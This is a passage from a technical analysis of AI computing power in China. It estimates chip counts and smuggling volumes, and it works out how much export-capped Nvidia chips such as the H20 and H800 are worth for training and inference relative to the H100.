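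By this method, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. 何 adds that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the chips by number. China's two shares imply that its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, as one would expect of a fleet with so many H20s.

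The 10% also fits the counts from revenue. ChinaTalk estimates that chips inside China, whether legally imported, smuggled or domestic, amount to about 1.8 million H100e. That is 9% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch estimates the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. The two estimates cover slightly different periods, and both convert chips by peak arithmetic performance, so any error in the conversion rates would affect both. Because the 10% combines imported and domestic chips, it can't confirm the number of H20s. An error of 300,000 H20s would change China's share of the world total by only about 0.2 percentage points.

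Customs records are more useful for finding chips that the revenue model assigns to the wrong country. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the same trade. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the data cover April 2024 to June 2025 and that recorded prices were $80,000 to $150,000 per server, which is typical of AI servers. If an H100 and its share of a server cost about $34,000, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 94,000 H100s. Stewart cautions that the gap resembles established smuggling cases but does not prove smuggling.

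### What a count can miss or count twice

**Orders and unsold stock.** Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware, so the model excludes unfilled orders. Counting orders instead would have added about 220,000 H20s, equivalent to the $2.5 billion that Nvidia could not ship in April 2025. Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer had buyers for. It later sold some of that stock to customers outside China. Epoch estimates one such sale at about $500 million, or roughly 44,000 H20s, and leaves those chips in the Chinese total because they make up only about 3% of it.

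Sales to China did not resume immediately after Washington said they could. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China in the previous quarter and had left the chip out of its forecast. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, which would have added 175,000 to 440,000 chips.

**Chips not yet installed.** Nvidia often sells to companies that assemble servers, and Epoch warns that a chip can then take weeks or months to reach a data centre and start work. While a fleet is growing, a count based on sales therefore overstates the computing power in use. The delay should hardly affect the count of compliant chips now, because the last large H20 deliveries were more than a year and a half ago.

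Epoch does not subtract chips that have worn out or been replaced. This makes little difference worldwide because most AI chips are new, but it could matter more for the A800s and H800s, which Nvidia stopped selling in October 2023. The oldest of these are now about four years old, and Epoch thinks a chip probably lasts between three and six years. If every A800 had already gone out of service, the compliant fleet would lose 7% of its chips and 10% of its H100e. Losing the H800s as well would remove about 41% of the H100e, because the remaining H20s do so little arithmetic.

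**Chips rented abroad.** Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Epoch credits those chips to the cloud company that owns them, so they do not appear under China. ChinaTalk includes them by adding up known projects, such as a data centre that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, and multiplying the total to allow for projects that nobody has found. This gives about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, which ChinaTalk calls the most uncertain part of its estimate. Either treatment is reasonable, but adding ChinaTalk's Chinese total to an American total based on ownership would count the rented chips twice.

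Smuggled chips are mostly uncapped H100s, H200s and B200s, so they do not belong in a count of compliant chips, but they may add more computing power than all the compliant chips combined. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two models of chip smuggling. The first starts with alleged cases of diversion, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e. Most of these chips come from two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro, some of whose employees US prosecutors have charged, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The model then adjusts for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10%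 to 80%. The second model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. The models' medians are 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, respectively. The agreement is encouraging, though both models rely on some of the same news reports.

Smuggled chips also create a risk of double counting. Nvidia's revenue already includes them as ordinary sales to buyers outside China, so a world total based on that revenue should not add them again. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled. An analyst who also counted all 136,000 as capacity that Chinese customers could rent would count those 50,000 twice.

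A newer figure points to more smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 4, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that includes power for servers and other computing equipment, it equals about one million H100s at Epoch's figure of 1,472 watts each, which is within Epoch's interval. If it covers only the chips' own TDP, it equals about 2.1 million, which is above the interval. Epoch's estimate ends in 2025, however, so another year of smuggling could explain part of the difference.

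### The latest totals by chip type

The table gives ChinaTalk's 2026 estimates for chips that Chinese customers bought legally or that Chinese companies made. The Nvidia, AMD and Huawei rows use Epoch's data.

| Chip | Number | H100e by peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (before October 2022) | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
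| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 22,000 |
| Huawei 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | about 1.2 million | 204,000 |

Huawei's chips therefore add up to about 700,000 H100e, compared with 440,000 for Nvidia's legal sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* also reports that Huawei has, on paper, overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, after the H20 ban interrupted Nvidia's exports.

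Counts of Chinese chips vary in quality. Cambricon publishes its total chip sales, which were 117,436 in 2025. Epoch subtracts about 7,200 small chips for other devices to get 110,000 Siyuan 590s. Adding the previous year's 25,000 brings the total to 135,000, whereas ChinaTalk attributes 170,000 chips to the company.

The table excludes the H200s that reached China in 2026. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales there were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, which would be about 80,000 to 109,000 chips if all were H200s sold at Epoch's 2025 prices. Measured by peak arithmetic performance, those chips would have added between a third and a half as much computing power as all the H20s Nvidia had sold to China.

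## What a capped chip is worth for training

Large training runs usually reach less than half of a chip's peak arithmetic. The share they reach is called utilisation, and it differs from one type of chip to another. A conversion rate for training therefore has to compare what the chips achieve:

training conversion rate = (chip's peak ÷ H100's peak) × (chip's utilisation ÷ H100's utilisation)

The H20 has 15% of the H100's peak throughput. If it ran at 60% utilisation on a job where the H100 reached 40%, it would do the work of about 0.22 of an H100 (0.15 × 60/40).

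### How engineers measure utilisation

Engineers calculate utilisation by measuring how many tokens each chip processes per second during the run, multiplying by the number of operations the model needs per token, and dividing by the chip's peak operations per second. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) traces this method, known as model FLOPs utilisation, to Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model.

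Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses on that token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the six as two times three. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations as making the prediction. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones.

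Published percentages differ in whether they include attention, and some compare a run in short number formats with the chip's 16-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does this for 4-bit training and explains that the result measures effective training speed, not how busy the 4-bit units are.

For the H100, 40% of the 16-bit peak is a reasonable benchmark. Meta reached 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Smaller runs can do better, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% for a run of about five days on 128 H100s. It also cites an estimate that even pure matrix multiplication reaches at most 794.5 trillion operations per second on an H100, or 80% of the peak.

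### What lowers utilisation

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, and one chip would take far too long to train it, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the model, process different parts of the batch, and combine their adjustments after every step. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few of the layers and passes its results to the next chip. A training step runs forward through the layers to make predictions, then backward through them to work out the adjustments. This leaves the later chips idle at the start and end of a step, and the earlier chips idle in the middle, in gaps that engineers call bubbles.

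Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications between chips, which then combine their results several times per layer. This creates so much traffic that engineers normally use tensor parallelism only within a server, where NVLink connects the chips. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, so each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to be sent back.

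*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the overhead of exchanging weights and adjustments at 10% to 15% on 64 chips, and the idle time ("bubbles") in a four-stage pipeline at 15% to 25%. Assigning a job to servers at random can slow training more than either. On a 512-chip cluster, the resulting network congestion can make the job two to three times slower.

Memory also affects what a chip is worth for training, because each chip has to store its share of the weights, the adjustments to those weights and many intermediate results. If these don't fit, engineers can spread the model over more chips, or discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The recalculation uses chip time but doesn't count towards utilisation.

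Failures also slow training, because when a chip or a link breaks, the whole run normally stops and restarts from a saved copy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on Nvidia's B300 that reached 21% of the 16-bit peak in steady running, but averaged 18% once the slow warm-up after restarts was included.

### The H800's slower links

The H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so it can be worth less only if its utilisation is lower. Within a server, an H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second over NVLink. An H800 can send 200, of which about 160 is achievable in practice, according to Zhao and colleagues. Between servers, the two chips communicate at the same speed. DeepSeek gave each H800 its own network adapter, which sends 50 gigabytes per second over an InfiniBand network, and the H100 cluster in *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025) has the same network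 speed.

The H800's slower NVLink slows training more when chips spend more of their time waiting for data. Sending the same data over NVLink takes an H800 2.25 times as long as an H100, so if an H100 spends a share *f* of its time waiting for NVLink, an H800 needs 1 + 1.25*f* times as long for the same step. It would then count as 0.94 of an H100 when *f* is 5%, 0.89 when it is 10%, and 0.80 when it is 20%. The loss could be greater if the H100 sends some of its data while computing and the H800's links are too slow to finish those transfers in time.

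ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, derived a simple test for this. Its paper *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) compares the time that chips spend calculating with the time they spend sending tokens to experts and back:

calculation time ÷ communication time ≈ 1.5 × expert width × (link bandwidth ÷ peak arithmetic)

The expert width is the number of intermediate values that an expert computes for each token. If the result is above 1, the chips can in principle do all of this communication while they calculate. The table applies the formula to each chip's one-way NVLink speed and peak 16-bit computing speed. It also shows how many operations each chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte from memory or send one byte over NVLink.

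| Chip | Operations per byte read from memory | Operations per byte sent over NVLink | Minimum expert width to hide NVLink traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 156 | 1,560 | 1,040 |
| H100 | 295 | 2,200 | 1,470 |
| H800 | 295 | 4,950 | 3,300 |
| H20 | 37 | 330 | 220 |

The A800 has more NVLink bandwidth relative to its compute than even the uncapped H100, so the 2022 bandwidth cut probably did little to reduce its value for training. The H800 does have too little bandwidth for its compute. DeepSeek-V3's experts are 2,048 wide, which is wide enough for an H100 to hide the NVLink traffic behind computation but too narrow for an H800.

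DeepSeek-V3, however, is too big to keep its experts inside one server. DeepSeek spread them over 64 chips in eight servers, so the tokens also had to cross the InfiniBand network. That network is the slowest link for a model like this, and the export rules did not restrict it. At 50 gigabytes per second, the formula gives a minimum width of about 13,200 for both the H800 and the H100.

### How DeepSeek worked around the cut

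DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that spreading the experts over several servers made communication take about as long as calculation. Chips that did one after the other would have been idle half the time. To reduce this idle time, DeepSeek used a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, in which a chip calculates with one small portion of the batch while it sends and receives data for another. DualPipe requires the cluster to hold two copies of the model's weights.

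DeepSeek also designed the model around its network. The model picks eight experts for each token, on at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, then travels over NVLink to the chips that hold its experts. This cuts InfiniBand traffic by up to half and moves some of it to NVLink, which even on an H800 is three to four times faster. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the traffic in that direction again.

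The company did not use tensor parallelism in training because the H800's NVLink made it inefficient. This required saving a lot of memory elsewhere, for example by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

DeepSeek still used 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks to move data, which left 15% fewer for calculation. The export rules were not the only cause, because H100 clusters also have to forward tokens between InfiniBand and NVLink. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes Nvidia's training software, whose optimisations for the H100 also focus on hiding communication. They include DeepEP, the communication library that DeepSeek wrote for its H800s.

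ByteDance's results suggest that good software can matter more than the NVLink cut. On the same H800s, its system trained a model with 352 billion weights 1.65 to 1.88 times as fast as a version of Nvidia's Megatron-LM software that used tensor parallelism within each server. The difference in training speed between an H800 and an H100 is probably much smaller. But the engineering takes time and skill, and a company that hadn't done it would lose more from the slower links than DeepSeek or ByteDance did.

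### The speed of DeepSeek-V3's training

DeepSeek published enough to work out how fast its H800s ran. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Pretraining, the main stage of training, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million H800-hours:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations

2.664 million hours × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds

3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ = 343 trillion operations per second per chip

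That is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak and 17% of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in 8-bit numbers but kept attention and some other steps in higher-precision formats, so neither peak is quite the right denominator. The 16-bit share is easier to compare with other runs, while the 8-bit share shows how much of the chip's peak speed went unused.

Zhao and colleagues report a higher speed of 385 trillion operations per second, or 39% of the 16-bit peak, because they include attention. This raises the count from 222 billion operations per token (six times 37 billion) to about 250 billion. They also report 432 trillion, or 44%, by counting attention between every pair of tokens, although each token only needs to attend to earlier ones. All three speeds are for the same run, which processed about 273 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips.

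The total of 2.664 million hours may leave out time lost to failures. It is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens multiplied by DeepSeek's rounded figure of 180,000 H800-hours per trillion. That figure matches the speed in Zhao and colleagues' test, so DeepSeek may have calculated the total from its normal training speed. The missing time may be small, because DeepSeek calls the run remarkably stable and says it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model.

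DeepSeek's 385 trillion operations per second per H800 is within the range of 376 to 425 trillion per H100 implied by Llama 3.1's utilisation, but the two training runs differed too much to show whether the H800 loses anything. DeepSeek had the advantage of training in 8-bit numbers, while Meta used 16-bit ones. But DeepSeek's job was harder in one respect, because its model had to send tokens to experts, while Llama 3.1 uses all its weights for every token. A fair test would train one model on both chips with software tuned for each.

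Without such a test, a rate of 0.8 to 1.0 seems reasonable for the H800, with 0.9 as a central guess. A rate of 0.9 corresponds to a workload in which an H100 spends about 9% of its time waiting for NVLink. The lower end of the range fits a model that depends heavily on tensor parallelism, and the upper end fits one designed around the H800, as DeepSeek-V3 was.

### Why the H20 may be worth more than 0.15

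The H20 has the opposite problem from the H800. Its arithmetic is very slow relative to its memory and links. An H100 has to perform about 295 operations for every byte it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, while an H20 needs only 37. Many training steps, such as sorting tokens by expert and gathering the results, involve little calculation per byte. An H100's arithmetic units sit mostly idle during these steps, so an H20 finishes them about as quickly.

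The best measurement comes from ByteDance, which trained the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8×7B separately on 32 H800s, 32 A100s and 32 H20s. Utilisation fell as the chips' arithmetic speed rose, so the H20 had the highest. *MegaScale-MoE* explains that steps that depend on memory take up a larger share of the time on a faster chip, and that matrix multiplication becomes less efficient if the memory can't supply data fast enough.

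The same pattern seems to hold for newer chips. The B300s in the *Beam Model Technical Report* each performed about 470 trillion operations per second, at 21% utilisation. That is 1.4 times what DeepSeek got from an H800, although the B300's peak is 2.3 times as high. The comparison is rough because the models and software differ.

If an H100 trains a model at 40% of its peak, an H20 could train it at 70% of its own. Suppose the H100's matrix multiplications run at 80% of its peak. They then take up half of its time, and the other half goes on reading memory, exchanging data and waiting. On an H20, the multiplications take 6.7 times as long. If everything else takes the same time as before, a job that takes an H100 one second takes an H20 0.5 × 6.7 + 0.5, or about 3.8 seconds, so the H20 is worth 0.26 of an H100.

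This is optimistic, because some of the waiting gets longer when the chips calculate more slowly. A pipeline bubble, for instance, lasts until other chips finish their work. If half of the H100's waiting time grows this way, the H20 needs 5.3 seconds and is worth 0.19 of an H100 at 51% utilisation.

The next table gives the rate under other assumptions. Its last column assumes higher H100 utilisation, as in a smaller or better-tuned run.

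| H20 utilisation | Rate if the H100 reaches 40% | Rate if the H100 reaches 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Even at 100% utilisation, an H20 would count as only 0.37 of an H100 running at 40%, so no plausible utilisation brings it near the 1.2 obtained by comparing memory bandwidth. For training, an H20 is likely worth 0.15 to 0.26 of an H100, and about 0.2 is a sensible middle value for a run of moderate size.

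For the reference fleet of January 2025, these rates give a total of 281,000 to 414,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 304,000 given by peak arithmetic. The 121,000 A800s count as about 38,000 H100s, the 116,000 H800s as 93,000 to 116,000, and the million H20s as 150,000 to 260,000. Compared with peak arithmetic, the H800 loses value and the H20 gains some, so the two corrections partly cancel out.

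The choice of rate matters more for claims about H20s alone. The Institute for Progress described an order for more than 1.3 million H20s as over six times the size of Colossus, then the largest AI cluster in the world. That is correct by chip count. For training, the order would match 195,000 to 340,000 H100s, or about 1 to 1.7 times a cluster of 200,000 H100s.

### Has anyone trained a large model on H20s?

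ByteDance's test shows that training on H20s works, but it used only 32 of them and measured speed rather than trying to produce a new model. Evidence that anyone has pretrained a large model on H20s is much weaker.

The usual candidate for a model trained on H20s is Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese internet company Tencent released in November 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion weights, of which it uses 52 billion for each token. Some researchers have taken the model's README file to mean that Tencent trained it on H20s. However, the training section in the copy of that file on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, explains how developers can fine-tune the finished model. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than pretraining, so a company could test it on a few H20s after pretraining the model on other chips.

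Tencent also had H800s, which are better for training than H20s. Its president, Martin Lau, said the company had been the first to order H800s and had enough of them to continue developing Hunyuan, according to Deng in *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*. Hunyuan-Large therefore shouldn't count as proof that H20s can pretrain a leading model, although Tencent may have used them, either mixed with H800s or alone while it kept the H800s for another model. Hunyuan-Large also provides no measured utilisation.

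H20s can also contribute to training through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Zhao and colleagues note that the speed of generating these answers can become a critical bottleneck. This step is inference, where the H20 is much stronger, so a company could generate the answers on H20s and adjust the weights on H800s.

How much H20s help depends on how the company trains. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, but only 5,000 of those came after pretraining and the extension to longer texts, so H20s would have saved almost nothing. Training a model to reason at length requires generating far more text.

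### Replacing one H100 with seven H20s

A conversion rate measured on 32 chips may not hold for a cluster of thousands. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in 54 days on 2,048 H800s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as H100s. It takes 6.7 H20s to match one H100's peak, so the same run would need about 13,700 H20s to finish in the same time at 17% of their 8-bit peak. At 25%, it would need 9,500, and at 35%, 6,800. Chinese companies bought about a million H20s in 2024, so the difficulty is making thousands of them work together on one model rather than getting enough chips.

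A larger cluster first needs a larger network. With the 64-port switches that DeepSeek used, an ordinary network with two layers of switches connects up to 2,048 chips. Beyond that, a company needs either a third layer, which adds delay, or a design like DeepSeek's, which puts each of a server's eight chips on a separate network. DeepSeek's design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, enough for 13,700 H20s. Matching the peak arithmetic of 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 H20s, slightly more than even a standard three-layer network can connect.

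Slower chips make network traffic easier to handle. An H20's peak computing rate is less than a sixth of an H100's, so with an equally fast network adapter it has more than six times as much bandwidth per operation. Congestion is therefore less of a concern than the number of chips, links and switches that have to work together.

Batch size also limits how many chips can usefully share a training run. The model learns from one batch at a time, and beyond a certain size, a bigger batch uses more text without improving the model much faster. DeepSeek processed 273 billion tokens a day at 19.9 seconds per step, which implies batches of about 63 million tokens, or about 31,000 per H800. Split across 13,700 H20s, the same batch would give each chip only about 4,600 tokens, little more than one of the 4,096-token sequences that DeepSeek trained on.

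ByteDance measured what happens when more chips share the same batch. It trained its 352-billion-weight model on 240 H800s and then on up to 1,440, with 720 sequences in the batch each time. Utilisation fell from 32.5% to 27.9%, a loss of about a seventh. The cause was pipeline bubbles. In a standard pipeline with *p* stages, which processes *m* portions of the batch in turn, the chips are idle for this share of the time:

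(*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

ByteDance's pipelines had 15 stages. Going from 240 chips to 1,440 raised the number of pipelines from two to twelve and cut the number of sequences each processed from 360 to 60. If each portion is one sequence, the formula gives an idle share of 4% in the smaller cluster and 19% in the larger one. That increase would reduce utilisation by about 16%, close to the 14% ByteDance found. When ByteDance enlarged the batch in proportion to the number of chips, speed rose almost in proportion too.

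An H20 cluster can partly solve this problem with tensor parallelism. The H20 kept the H100's full NVLink speed, so tensor parallelism adds little overhead inside a server, and a company can use the server's eight H20s almost like one large chip with 1.2 times an H100's peak arithmetic speed. The cluster then needs fewer pipelines, and each pipeline gets more of the batch. With 16-stage pipelines and eight H20s per stage, 13,700 H20s would form about 107 pipelines with 144 sequences each. DeepSeek's H800s formed 128 pipelines with 120 sequences each, so the H20 cluster's pipeline bubbles should be no worse than DeepSeek's.

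Failures have no similar remedy. Zhao and colleagues point out that the probability of a failure somewhere in a cluster grows in proportion to the cluster's size. If each chip, with its share of the server and network, fails once in 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 2,048 chips has a failure about once a day, and one of 13,700 has a failure every 3.6 hours. If each failure wastes 20 minutes, the smaller cluster loses 1.4% of its time and the larger one 9%. Errors that corrupt a calculation without stopping it also become more frequent, and they are harder to find.

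These losses could cancel most of the H20's advantage in utilisation. If an H20 is worth 0.19 of an H100 in a small cluster and loses a further seventh of that value in a large one, it is worth 0.16 there. The simple ratio of peak arithmetic speeds may therefore be roughly right for the largest training runs, although no published run on thousands of H20s confirms this.

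## What a capped chip is worth for inference

The H20's fast memory helps most when a chip generates text for only a few users. In most commercial services, each chip serves dozens of users at once, so an H20 counts as between 0.15 H100s, based on peak arithmetic, and 1.2 H100s, based on memory bandwidth. When the Chinese company Ant Group served DeepSeek-R1 this way, each H20 produced about a third as much text as an H100 or H800.

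### The roofline model

Engineers often estimate a chip's speed with the roofline model, which assumes that the chip can calculate and read its memory at the same time. Whichever takes longer sets the pace:

time for a step = the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic) and (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

Which one is larger depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, meaning how many operations the chip performs for each byte it reads. The two times are equal when the intensity matches the chip's peak arithmetic divided by its memory bandwidth. For 8-bit numbers, this changeover point is:

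H100: 1,979 trillion ÷ 3.35 trillion = 591 operations per byte

H20: 296 trillion ÷ 4.0 trillion = 74 operations per byte

Memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed below the changeover point, and arithmetic limits it above that point. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts decode for a single user at only one or two operations per byte, and prefill near or above the changeover point.

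The H20's conversion rate depends on how many operations a job needs per byte. If it needs fewer than 74, bandwidth limits both chips, and an H20 is worth 4.0 ÷ 3.35, or 1.19 H100s. If it needs more than 591, arithmetic limits both, and an H20 is worth 0.15 H100s. In between, arithmetic limits the H20 while bandwidth limits the H100. The rate there is 88 divided by the number of operations per byte, so it is 1.0 at 88 operations per byte and 0.5 at 177.

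### One model at different batch sizes

Qwen3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a convenient example because it uses all its weights for every token and fits on one chip. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI company StepFun, lists 62.4 billion operations per token for this model, excluding attention. At two operations per weight, that means 31.2 billion weights, which take up 31.2 gigabytes at 8 bits each.

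A chip that serves several users generates one token for each of them in every step. It reads the weights once for the whole batch, so the arithmetic intensity is twice the number of tokens in the batch. The table applies the roofline formula to short conversations, in which the chip reads little besides the weights.

| Tokens processed together | H100 time (ms) | H20 time (ms) | H20's conversion rate |
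|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 1.19 |
| 32 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 1.19 |
| 44 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 9.3 | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 9.3 | 27.0 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 9.3 | 54.0 | 0.17 |
| 512 | 16.1 | 108 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 (prefill of a long document) | 315 | 2,108 | 0.15 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 tokens and the H100 at 295. Below 295 tokens, adding users barely slows the H100.

The table compares the chips at the same batch size, but an operator with plenty of users would give the H100 a bigger batch. An H100 takes 9.3 milliseconds to read the weights. In that time it can do the calculations for 295 tokens, while an H20 can do them for only 44. With the same response time and unlimited demand, the H20 is therefore worth only 0.15 H100s in decode as well. It is worth 1.19 only if batches have to stay small, probably most often because of a lack of memory. Batches may also be small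 because there are too few users or because the service has to respond faster than an H100 can read the weights.

### How many conversations fit in memory

While a model generates text, the chip stores a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier tokens. The record grows with the conversation. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* gives its size for Qwen3 32B as 1.07 gigabytes at about 8,000 tokens and 4.29 gigabytes at about 32,000.

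After storing the weights, an H100 has about 49 gigabytes left, enough for 45 of the shorter conversations or 11 of the longer ones. An H20 has about 65 gigabytes left, enough for 60 or 15. All of these counts are far below the 295 tokens at which an H100 would reach its arithmetic limit.

The chip also has to read each user's record at every step, and it can't reuse that record for other users. These reads involve little arithmetic, which suits the H20. The next table adds the time to read the records to the time to work through the weights, assuming each chip holds as many conversations as fit.

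| Conversation length | H100 step (ms) | H100 tokens per second | H20 step (ms) | H20 tokens per second | H20's conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 23.7 | 1,900 | 28.7 | 2,090 | 1.10 |
| 32,000 tokens | 23.4 | 470 | 23.9 | 628 | 1.34 |

For the longer conversations, the H20's rate is higher than its bandwidth advantage alone would give, because it can serve 15 users in almost the same time the H100 takes to serve 11.

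Memory capacity matters differently for models that don't fit on one chip. At 8 bits each, DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes, so a company can run the model on one server and avoid the slower network between servers.

Nvidia has also made an H20 with 141 gigabytes of memory. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes a system that uses this version for decode and the 96-gigabyte version for prefill, which doesn't have to keep each conversation's record for long. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, and at first each chip had room for only one conversation of a million tokens. The engineers made room for four by storing the experts' weights in 4 bits and keeping a more compact record of each conversation. With the improved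 software, the additional room raised a chip's output from 67 tokens per second for one such conversation to 177 for four.

### Is the H20 20% faster than the H100?

In November 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that the H20 would be over 20% faster than the H100 in language-model inference, which fits the top of the batch-size table. In *Ban the H20*, an article for ChinaTalk, Somala writes that the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second at its peak and takes 25% less time between tokens at low batch sizes. The H20's extra bandwidth explains the first figure, but would shorten the time between tokens by only 16%. The rest of the reduction would have to come from something else, such as fitting a model on fewer chips.

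People often leave out these conditions when they repeat the claim. IFP wrote that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 "for inference tasks" when it urged the US government to block an order for 1.3 million H20s, but it didn't mention batch size or the difference between prefill and decode. A reader could conclude that the order was worth almost 1.6 million H100s for any kind of inference, when it could be worth only an eighth of that for prefill.

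Some direct evidence suggests a smaller advantage. An article on the website BestHub reports a test of single chips running Llama2-13B, an older model, in 16-bit numbers at a batch size of 16. The H20 was on average 1.1 times as fast as the H100 across three combinations of input and output length. It was slower in prefill and faster in decode, as the roofline model predicts. The article gives few details, so the test is weak evidence for the exact figure.

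At very small batch sizes, bandwidth matters less than the roofline model suggests. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured how long an H100 takes to generate one token for one user. For Llama-3.1-8B with about 2,000 tokens of context, reading the memory should have taken 4.9 milliseconds, but the whole step took 16.1. An A100 took 19.3 milliseconds, so the H100 was only 1.2 times as fast despite having almost 1.7 times the bandwidth. If the other 11 milliseconds stayed the same on an H20, its higher bandwidth would save 0.8 milliseconds, and the chip would be worth 1.05 H100s.

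*Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) found similar gaps. On H100s, the roofline model's predictions were off by an average of 40% for decode and 57% for prefill. In small-batch decode, much of the time went on fixed overheads, such as starting many small calculations and waiting for the server's main processor. In prefill, the chips did not reach their peak arithmetic rate. The roofline model is therefore more useful for judging which chip suits a workload than for predicting how long the work will take.

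The H20's advantage also depends on the version of the H100. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) tested an H100 NVL, which has a memory bandwidth of 3.9 terabytes per second. The H20's bandwidth is only 3% higher.

The same paper points out that the matrix units in Hopper chips work on blocks of 64 rows, which can slow the H20 in particular. If each row belongs to one token, a batch of 16 takes as much arithmetic as a batch of 64. An H100 can usually do the wasted work while it waits for its memory, but an H20 can't. In the Qwen3 example, the H20 would need 13.5 milliseconds instead of 7.8 for any batch of up to 64 tokens, and its rate would be 0.69 even for a single user.

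Software can avoid much of this waste. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how Ant Group swapped the two matrices in each multiplication, so that the tokens lie along the side that Hopper can divide into groups of eight. This raised throughput by about 8% at batch sizes of two and four. The gain is much smaller than the worst case in the Qwen3 example, which suggests the waste was only part of what slowed the chips.

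A more recent result shows that arithmetic speed matters little for a single user. LMSYS reports that one server with eight 141-gigabyte H20s generated up to 271 tokens per second with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The best reported speed on Nvidia's B300 was 384 tokens per second, 1.42 times the H20's. The B300 has 1.67 times the H20's memory bandwidth, and its peak 4-bit arithmetic rate is about 46 times the H20's peak 8-bit rate. The B300 speed comes from a separate report, so the two tests may have differed in other ways.

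### H20s and H800s serving DeepSeek-R1

Serving one user at a time is expensive, so operators usually combine many users' requests into batches. As Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) describe in *InferenceX v2*, a larger batch produces more tokens in total, but each user receives them more slowly. Any comparison of throughput therefore has to hold the speed per user constant.

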